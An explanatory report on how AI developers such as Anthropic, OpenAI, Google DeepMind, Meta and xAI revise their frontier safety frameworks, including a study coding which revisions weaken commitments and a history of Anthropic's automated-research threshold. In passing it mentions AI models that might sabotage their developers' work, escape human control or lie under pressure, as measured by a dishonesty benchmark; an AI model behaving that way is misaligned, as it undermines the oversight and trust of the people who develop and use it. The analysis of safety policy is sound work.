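# How AI developers revise, weaken and tighten their safety frameworks

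## Safety frameworks and the record of their revisions

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as someone starting a pandemic with a model's help or AI systems slipping out of human control. The developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the protections it will add once a model has those abilities, and what it will do if the protections are not ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

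METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, that September, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In May 2024, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more have since made the same commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

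### What a framework contains

Most frameworks centre on an if-then rule. A typical one, in the 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, covers any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic may deploy such a model only with a set of protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

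The "if" half of that rule is a capability threshold, which describes a level of ability that calls for stronger protection. Developers write thresholds for a handful of risk categories, and METR found that the three most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI tracks roughly those three. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning models that act against their operators' intentions, while Meta's 2025 text dealt only with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological weapons. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

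Some developers set more than one threshold in a category. At OpenAI, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" if, among other things, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's equivalent is the critical capability level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines this as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it.

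Threshold definitions can be intricate. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible reason. A footnote explains that doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in "effective scaleup" (more computing power multiplied by better algorithms), a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain, not an eighteenfold one.

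The "then" half of the rule deals with safeguards, measures against misuse, theft or loss of control of a model. Anthropic's ASL-3 set includes classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers), access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It also includes security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A framework also has to specify what the developer will do if the safeguards are not ready. The strictest option is a pause commitment, a promise to halt training or release until they are. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. That count predates Anthropic's version 3.0 of February 2026, which made the company's pause conditions depend on what its competitors do.

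The frameworks' governance rules specify who makes decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, judges whether safeguards reduce the risk enough and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a formal role in overseeing the company.

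Some statements in a safety framework bind the developer more strongly than others. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) uses "commitment" for any statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" down to "may". This broad definition is useful because much revision consists of changing a promise from "will" to "may" or back. Developers also make some promises outside the main document. Anthropic keeps its goals for improving safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It handles its legal obligations in a separate compliance framework.

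### Why the wording matters

Outsiders cannot watch a company decide whether to release a model, but they can read its safety framework, and a growing number of people now measure companies against these documents. Academics and nonprofits grade the frameworks; Zhu cites one assessment that scored twelve developers on 65 criteria. Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and its staff can report suspected violations anonymously. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to maintain one.

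All of these checks compare a company's conduct with its own commitments, which it can change. METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for updates. Only two other elements, deployment safeguards and accountability, appeared in every framework. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Trust, without needing the agreement of a regulator or outside auditor.

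Anthropic never hid that it could revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that this was always possible, and that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Both points seem right. The policy disclosed the power to revise, but a reader who saw a firm "we will" had little reason to weigh it against a clause about amendments elsewhere in the document.

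When a company revises its safety framework, it changes the standard against which its conduct is checked. Zhu observes that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. A company can fully meet this year's framework while doing less than last year's required, and the auditor needs the old versions to notice.

### The versions so far

Zhu assembled the revision records from the developers' pages and announcements and from copies saved in the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages. The table shows the records as of September 2026 for the seven developers that have issued more than one labelled version of their safety frameworks.

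| Developer | Framework | Versions and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sept 2023), 2.0 (15 Oct 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 Feb 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023), 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 Feb 2025), 3.0 (22 Sept 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
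| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; from version 2, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025), 2 (7 April 2026) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025), second version (Feb 2026) |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | First version (17 June 2024), 2.0 (7 July 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework; from December 2025, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025), then 20 Aug 2025, 30 Dec 2025 and 30 June 2026 |

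That makes 26 versions and 19 revisions. The other five developers on METR's list had each published one labelled version, Magic in July 2024 and the other four in February 2025.

Developers have been releasing new versions more often. Ten of the 26 versions came out between February and July 2026. Anthropic released five of them in nineteen weeks, after taking twenty months to release its first four. OpenAI is the only one of the seven developers that released no new version in that period, though in May 2026 it published a companion document, also named the Frontier Governance Framework.

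Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. Zhu ignores rewording and counts only material changes, which alter what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 and five between 3.0 and 3.1. xAI made one material change between its two drafts of February 2025, which were ten days apart.

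Developers also sometimes replace a framework file without giving it a new version label. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link. But when Meta replaced its version 1.1 in March 2025, it narrowed the class of models that the framework covered, so copies of "version 1.1" downloaded a few months apart could differ in scope.

Many developers publish a guide to their revisions, such as a changelog or a redline. A changelog lists what changed, and a redline is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked.

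### Revision, breach, reinterpretation and changes of practice

A table of versions records only one of the ways a developer can depart from what it said before. Critics and companies often misunderstand each other because they are thinking of different kinds of departure.

A developer revises its safety framework when it changes the text, and breaches it when it fails to keep a commitment in the existing text. A revision can closely follow a breach. In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its page of policy updates that it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0 in several instances during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval ended, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. By Anthropic's own assessment, these lapses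 posed minimal risk, and nothing it disclosed suggests otherwise. The same day, it released version 2.0, which extended the interval to six months on the grounds that rushed testing was worse testing. The late evaluation breached version 1.0, but one on the same schedule would have met the new interval.

A developer that expects to miss a deadline in its safety framework can avoid a recorded breach by revising the framework before the deadline rather than after it.

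Reinterpretation is harder to spot because the developer changes what it takes the words to mean without changing the words themselves. Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and any policy on such an unsettled subject will need someone to do that. The 2024 self-review includes a borderline case. Version 1.0 named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could act on its own. Without amending the policy, Anthropic replaced them with tasks it considered better, and it later acknowledged that one could read the text as requiring an amendment.

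Outsiders have trouble even telling whether a developer has reinterpreted its framework. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a dispute over whether the company had quietly moved one of its evaluation thresholds. The post concluded that Anthropic "didn't clearly change policy" but had either used a poor early-warning test or come to see the tasks as very easy without saying so in its report. An apology and a public correction followed.

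A developer can also resolve an ambiguity publicly by rewriting the text. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the pace of progress, while others could have read it as doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress, and Anthropic described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. That description is fair if the company had always meant the pace of progress. But researchers could probably double their productivity well before the pace of progress doubled, so the reading Anthropic ruled out would have triggered the threshold sooner. Because Anthropic made the change in the policy itself, anyone can compare the two versions and argue about it.

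Finally, a developer can change what it does without changing the text of its framework or how it interprets that text. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several such steps in an essay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research into making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

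Version 3.4 required none of those steps, though it states that the company remains free to hold back a model in circumstances the policy does not cover. Anthropic's practice therefore became stricter than its framework, and someone reading only the framework would not know it. Practice can also become less strict without any change to the framework. Where a commitment says only that the developer "may" do something, the developer can stop doing it without breaking a promise.

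A company can change its published safety plans without revising its framework, by editing a companion document. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework lists, among the company's plans, internal testing that is better than its outside bug hunters at finding ways around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the corresponding goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. That edit was harmless enough, since the goal was finished.

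*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the November measures as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". If Anthropic writes the 14-day wait into its Responsible Scaling Policy, that revision will tighten the policy. Until then, the company could drop the wait without amending the policy.

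## What counts as weakening a commitment

Many revisions are hard to classify because a company can loosen one part of a promise while tightening another, or keep a promise but move it to a different document. People who argue about whether a company has weakened its safety framework therefore need a rule that two readers can apply to the same texts with the same result. Zhu wrote a codebook for this purpose, to be used in comparing successive versions of a framework.

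### The definition

The unit of comparison is a single commitment. A sentence counts as a commitment if its subject is the company, or a named role inside it, and it either uses a verb of commitment or describes a practice in the present tense. "We test our models" and "we will test our models" both count, because companies use the present tense in policies to describe their standing practices. Conditional promises also count, but definitions, descriptions of risks, reports of past tests and statements about what other people should do don't.

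A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of the six dimensions introduced earlier: scope, threshold or trigger, actor, strength, disclosure and consequence. Adding or removing an outside party counts as a change of actor.

Zhu ranks the wording of commitments on four levels of strength. The strongest level contains "must", "will", "commit to" and present-tense statements of practice. The second contains "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third contains "may", "could" and "consider", and the weakest contains "recommend" and "encourage".

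Zhu rejected the simpler option of using the ladder alone because most of the material changes involved scope, actor or consequence. A promise can also weaken while its verb stays the same. Microsoft still says it "will" discuss possible improvements to its framework, but at least every twelve months instead of every six, which halves the number of discussions it has committed to.

Rewording a commitment without changing its strength, reordering text and correcting typos are not material changes. Zhu treats a list after "including" as fixing what the commitment covers, so dropping an item is material, but treats a list after "for example" or "such as" as only illustrative. This distinction comes from legal drafting and assumes that framework writers choose between these terms as carefully as lawyers do, which may not always be true.

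Each commitment in the earlier version is then labelled retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Commitments in the later version that have no predecessor are labelled added.

When a revision weakens a commitment in some ways and strengthens it in others, Zhu codes the commitment as weakened and flags it as mixed. This rule tilts the results slightly towards weakening. Counting removals and relocations as weakening, Zhu finds that 75% of changes to existing commitments weaken them, or 70% without the mixed cases.

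### How Zhu applied the definition

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers. Of these, 31 were labelled versions, nine were files that developers had replaced without a new label, and three were Korean-language texts from Naver. Zhu also gathered nine companion documents to distinguish commitments that had been moved from those that had been removed.

The main analysis tracks 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting a commitment again each time it appears in a new pair. These pairs leave out seven of the nineteen revisions, and five of those seven are Anthropic revisions that came with a redline.

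A Claude model coded the rows first, recording both texts word for word and a reason for each decision. Zhu then decided 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, which led to one change. Next, the same model recoded everything three times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of those runs differed from the existing codes, and had fresh copies of the model recode them blind. These checks changed 19 decisions about whether a change was material and 43 about its outcome. Two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, then coded a sample of 50 rows.

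The table shows how well the coders agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column concerns whether the company had announced the change, in the rows where that question applies.

| Comparison | Material or not | Outcome | Announced or not |
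|---|---|---|---|
| The three repeat runs with one another | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| The repeat runs with the final codes | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Blind recoding of the 249 disputed rows with Zhu's re-examined codes | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with the final codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The 0.43 understates how well the coders agreed. They gave the same code to 93% of those rows, but nearly all the rows were material, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance. The more serious problem is in the last column, where the two outside models scored below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Zhu's codes for the direction of a change are therefore much more dependable than the codes for whether the company announced it.

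The study's main limitation is that no human coded the texts independently of Zhu, who also wrote the codebook and settled the disputed rows. High agreement among Claude models shows that they apply the rules consistently, but they could share misreadings. Anthropic, which makes all of them, is also one of the companies under study. On the fifty-row sample, the two outside models found weakening in 77% and 78% of the changes to existing commitments, compared with 85% in Zhu's coding, so Zhu may lean slightly towards finding it. Zhu has released the coding sheet with both texts for every row, so readers can check each verdict.

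### Three hard cases

Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, it writes a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and changes to the company's analysis of possible threats. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" (what the company learns after release). The promise moved from the first rung of the ladder to the third, and Zhu codes it as weakened.

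Google made some of the surrounding text stricter. It added that it will submit material updates to a safety case for internal review. For models that can speed up AI research, it now also requires approval of the safety case before large-scale use inside the company, whereas version 2.0 required approval only before general release. But these separate commitments don't restore the promise to update.

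"Weakened" seems right, because a company that never revisited a safety case would have broken version 2.0 but would not break version 3.0. One could still say that the old promise was never worth much, since it set no date or frequency. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, Google dropped "if deemed necessary" and mentioned information about incidents as a reason for updates, but kept "may".

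Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) classed a model as high-risk if it gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack but was not enough to make the attack possible. The rule for such a model was "Do not release", and Meta was to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels". In version 2, Meta changed the rule to "Deploy with mitigations". According to the text that Zhu reproduces, Meta will not deploy such a model externally without "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations can withstand attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Zhu codes the change as weakened and flags it as mixed.

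How much Meta gave up depends on how one reads the old text. If "Do not release" permanently ruled out any model that had once tested as high-risk, Meta abandoned a firm promise. But the same table allowed the release of moderate-risk models, so the old text may also have meant that Meta could release a model once mitigations had reduced its risk to moderate. On this reading, the new text mainly adds a special standard of proof for that step, which the old text lacked.

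Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, executives now assign a risk level based on tests that typically use the model before Meta has added safety mitigations. A flat "Do not release" would therefore block even a model whose risks Meta had since dealt with, which helps explain the new rule.

The change to this rule is fairly described as mixed. The evidence test is an improvement, but the default has moved from withholding the model to releasing it on conditions, and Meta's own executives judge whether those conditions are met. Meta called version 2 "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). That is defensible for the document as a whole, in which Zhu found slightly more strengthened commitments than weakened ones and 57 new ones, but it doesn't show whether this particular rule became more rigorous.

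In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to developing plans for auditing its security programme. It expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based tests of whether its controls worked, and regular attacks by well-known expert testers with a record in competitions. Version 3.0 no longer includes these plans. The closest remaining text is in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Zhu first coded the plans as removed, then changed the code to relocated after all three repeat runs matched them to that sentence.

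The wording moved up the ladder, from "we expect" to a present-tense statement of practice. The compliance framework also exists to meet legal duties, so Anthropic might face greater consequences for breaking the new sentence than for breaking the old plans. But the new sentence is far easier to satisfy, because it doesn't mention sampling and no longer describes how qualified the testers should be. Someone who checks Anthropic against its Responsible Scaling Policy alone will not find the sentence.

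Zhu relied on the compliance framework's July 2026 text because the site that hosts it no longer had the earlier versions. Readers therefore cannot check there whether the sentence was already in the framework when the audit plans were removed from the policy in February.

It is better to judge each relocation by where the promise ends up than to count them all as weakenings. A company that moves a promise into a list of recommendations for the industry is no longer bound by it, but moving it into a compliance document can preserve or even strengthen it. Zhu's overall result doesn't depend on this choice, because there were only eight relocations and the share of weakening stays at 75% without them.

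### Vaguer texts and unworkable promises

A developer might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Google notes in its framework that its security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends there. "Weakened" therefore describes what a company has promised, and a weakened promise is poor evidence about what the company does.

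A harder objection is that a company may drop a promise because it could not realistically keep it. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said it was aiming for "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but still achievable. It dropped, among other promises, one to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances. If an old promise was unworkable and the new one is not, the company may end up doing more for safety than before, and calling that a weakening can seem perverse.

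Whether dropping an unworkable promise counts as weakening a commitment depends partly on what "unworkable" means. If nobody knows how to do what a company promised, little is lost when the company drops the promise. But "unworkable" can also mean that keeping the promise would let competitors pull ahead. In that case, the company had promised to accept a disadvantage and is withdrawing the promise just when it would have to accept it.

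Both kinds of change are weakenings under Zhu's definition, because each lets the company do something the earlier text ruled out. A company may have good reasons to weaken a commitment, but the definition rightly makes no exception for them, since any company could then avoid the label by calling its old promise unrealistic.

### Scoring the whole framework instead

Stelling and colleagues instead score the quality of each framework as a whole. They rate each developer from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Human researchers did the scoring and reviewed one another's work, though they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about individual scores.

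The two methods can make the same company look very different. Cohere has published only one version of its framework, so it has never weakened a commitment. Anthropic has more weakened, removed or relocated commitments in Zhu's data than any other developer, partly because it had made more commitments. Counting weakenings is therefore a bad way to rank companies, since it favours those that committed to little.

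Comparing commitments one by one also gives each equal weight, so Microsoft's less frequent discussions count as much as the loss of a pause commitment. The method misses promises that were absent from the start, which scoring can detect. Stelling and colleagues, for example, found that nine of the twelve developers scored 0% on committing to look for previously unknown risks.

Scores can also miss a weakened commitment. The criteria assess whether a company commits to a process, not how good the process is, so a developer could score well on capability thresholds set too high to be useful. The score doesn't change when a developer weakens a commitment that none of the 65 criteria covers, and it may not change when the developer slightly weakens one they do cover, because the scale has only seven steps. Google DeepMind's new wording on safety cases lowered its score for monitoring whether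 safeguards still work, but "may be updated if deemed necessary" still received 50%.

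## Redefined thresholds and dropped risk categories

A company can change what a promise requires by redefining a term the promise uses. Anthropic, for instance, commits to a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report (its regular published assessment of the dangers its models pose) covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Two of Anthropic's promises to delay development in certain competitive situations also depend on that term. When the company rewrites the threshold, it changes when all three promises apply, though their wording stays the same.

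Readers who look only for broken or deleted promises will miss redefinitions. Under Zhu's codebook, a definition isn't a commitment, so a redefinition counts only as a change to the trigger or scope of the promises that depend on that definition.

Some developers have raised a threshold, so that a model must be more capable before a promise applies. Others have removed a number from a threshold, which gives them more discretion in deciding whether a model has reached it. A company can also narrow a term, for example by defining "attackers" to include fewer people, or drop a risk category, which removes all its promises to test for that risk and guard against it.

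### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other threshold. It introduced the threshold in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, because models that can do AI research could bring unpredictable advances faster than the company could evaluate them. A model would cross the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. When Anthropic announced that version, it said such a model would need stronger security, potentially at ASL-4 or higher.

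In version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration. Anthropic called the updates in this version minor and said they clarified which thresholds would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. The thresholds described the same abilities as before, but Anthropic now paired AI R&D-4 with ASL-3 security. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job therefore no longer needed the higher level of security that the company had earlier said it might require.

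Anthropic was still committed to writing an "affirmative case" once a model reached AI R&D-4. This document would identify the main risks from a model that pursues its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

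Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0, which merged the two thresholds into one. A model would now cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously spelled out AI R&D-5 in this way. The company had kept the higher threshold and dropped the lower one, along with the promise of an affirmative case.

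The largest increase in the threshold came between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act once a model could replace its most junior researchers. Version 3.0 allowed it to wait until AI had doubled the pace of progress in the field, which might happen much later.

In place of what it removed, Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months and added a separate category for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A model falls into that category once it could plausibly carry out sabotage with severe long-term consequences, which is a fairly low bar. A model near the old AI R&D-4 threshold would therefore still get a written analysis of much the same danger, but Anthropic no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level before going ahead.

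Anthropic may have dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold when it released version 3.0 because nobody could measure it well, or because the company expected to cross it soon. GovAI reports that Anthropic itself argued that costly safeguards had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Under that argument, the two explanations are hard to separate, because the closer a model gets to a threshold, the harder it is to rule out that the model has crossed it.

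In version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026, Anthropic specified that the threshold refers to the pace of AI progress. This ruled out the easier reading, under which doubling researchers' productivity would be enough to meet it. On its policy updates page, Anthropic called this a clarification, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to make the threshold better reflect what it had intended.

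Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4, in July 2026. One route to crossing it, replacing the company's whole research staff, is far more demanding than replacing one junior researcher. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and here the policy sets several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research.
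- That progress is also at double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without a significant contribution from AI.
- It is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even further.

The second condition settles how to treat cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that AI capabilities used to improve by ten points a year. After the easy gains run out, the pace would fall to four points a year without AI's help, but it stays at ten because AI does much of the research. AI has more than doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, even though the trend shows no acceleration.

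Anthropic decided that a case like this would not cross the threshold, because AI's contribution might only offset a slowdown from other causes and leave the trend unchanged. The threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing speed. That is a sensible way to define an explosion in capabilities. But in the example above, AI is already responsible for most of the progress, so the company would depend heavily on models whose mistakes or sabotage could affect their successors, a situation that AI R&D-4 came closer to covering.

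The change of baseline could also make the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.0 measured acceleration against progress between 2018 and 2024, while version 3.4 uses the fastest progress over an extended period without significant help from AI. If progress sped up in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, the faster pace could raise the baseline, and AI would have to double a higher rate.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the new wording "harder to parse but fine". The table sums up the steps.

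| Version | What Anthropic changed | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Split one threshold into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | None, but the lower level now went with ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Replaced both with the definition of the higher one | Raised it substantially |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Specified the pace of progress, not productivity | Mostly clarified it, but excluded an easier reading |
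| 3.4 (July 2026) | Excluded cases where AI only keeps progress steady | Raised it for those cases |

### Declaring the threshold met

Anthropic had to apply the new definition in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Anthropic judged that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that a speedup in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, though it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

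That last point is close to the case Anthropic had just excluded. Version 3.4 clarified that it was not enough for AI to be mainly sustaining a fast trend that other factors had started. The July revision may therefore have made the August judgement easier to reach.

METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and checked the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not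 crossed the threshold.

A factor of 1.97 is less than two, but probably no one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough for the difference to matter. On the day METR published its review, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That finding doesn't show whether the threshold was met either, because the threshold uses a different baseline and depends on what caused the acceleration.

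Anthropic changed its position over the following days in its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions. The original, dated 26 October, stated that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, announced that the company had met it. The company based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on what it had seen from current ones.

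One day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the card, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. The system card assesses a single model, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to being able to replace its research staff. The filing concerns the pace of the company's work across models. Since version 3.4 counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, the company can meet the threshold before any existing model does.

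Counting expected acceleration makes the threshold more useful, because a threshold based only on observed results could be triggered too late. Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and on 2 November it added that this had occurred before. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the company has already done the research behind it.

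However, outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or when it expected the acceleration. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The declaration still weakens the suspicion that Anthropic kept moving the threshold to avoid ever declaring that it had been met. Anthropic made the declaration four months after the last revision, in a document where a false statement could expose the company to shareholder lawsuits.

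But crossing this threshold now requires less of Anthropic than it once would have. Under version 3.4, the company's own plan for the threshold includes ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports that outside experts review. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves appears only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

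### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Google DeepMind also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially "(e.g. 2x)" from its 2020 to 2024 rate. In version 3.0, seven months later, the company removed the "2x" and replaced the dates with "historical rates". It also dropped "can", so the threshold now covers only a model that has already been used this way.

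Without the number, the threshold could be stricter or looser, depending on what Google DeepMind counts as substantial. A 50% speedup might be enough, or the company might require a tripling. An outsider who showed that the rate of progress had doubled could previously cite the company's own example to argue that the threshold had been met, but now the company can reply that it meant something else. Removing the dates adds to the ambiguity, because "historical rates" could come to include recent years in which AI was already helping.

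Dropping "can" makes the threshold harder to reach. A model able to double the pace of research would have crossed the old threshold before anyone used it, but under the new wording the pace must actually double first.

This edit also shows a weakness in Zhu's method for identifying material changes. Zhu treats anything after "for example" as illustrative, so under a strict reading of the method, the loss of "e.g. 2x" would be immaterial. But a reader would have relied on that figure more than on the word "substantially", because it was the only measurable part of the threshold.

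xAI lost a firmer number. In its framework of August 2025, it said it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when it is under pressure to lie. The company later dropped this limit.

The limit was weak, since a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass. MASK also covers only one kind of dishonesty, and a company could train a model to do well on it without making it more honest elsewhere. But the limit was one of the few in any framework that let a published result show, without further interpretation, that a company should not release a model. A company that finds its limit too crude can replace it with a better one, but if it has no limit, the decision depends on its general judgement about risk.

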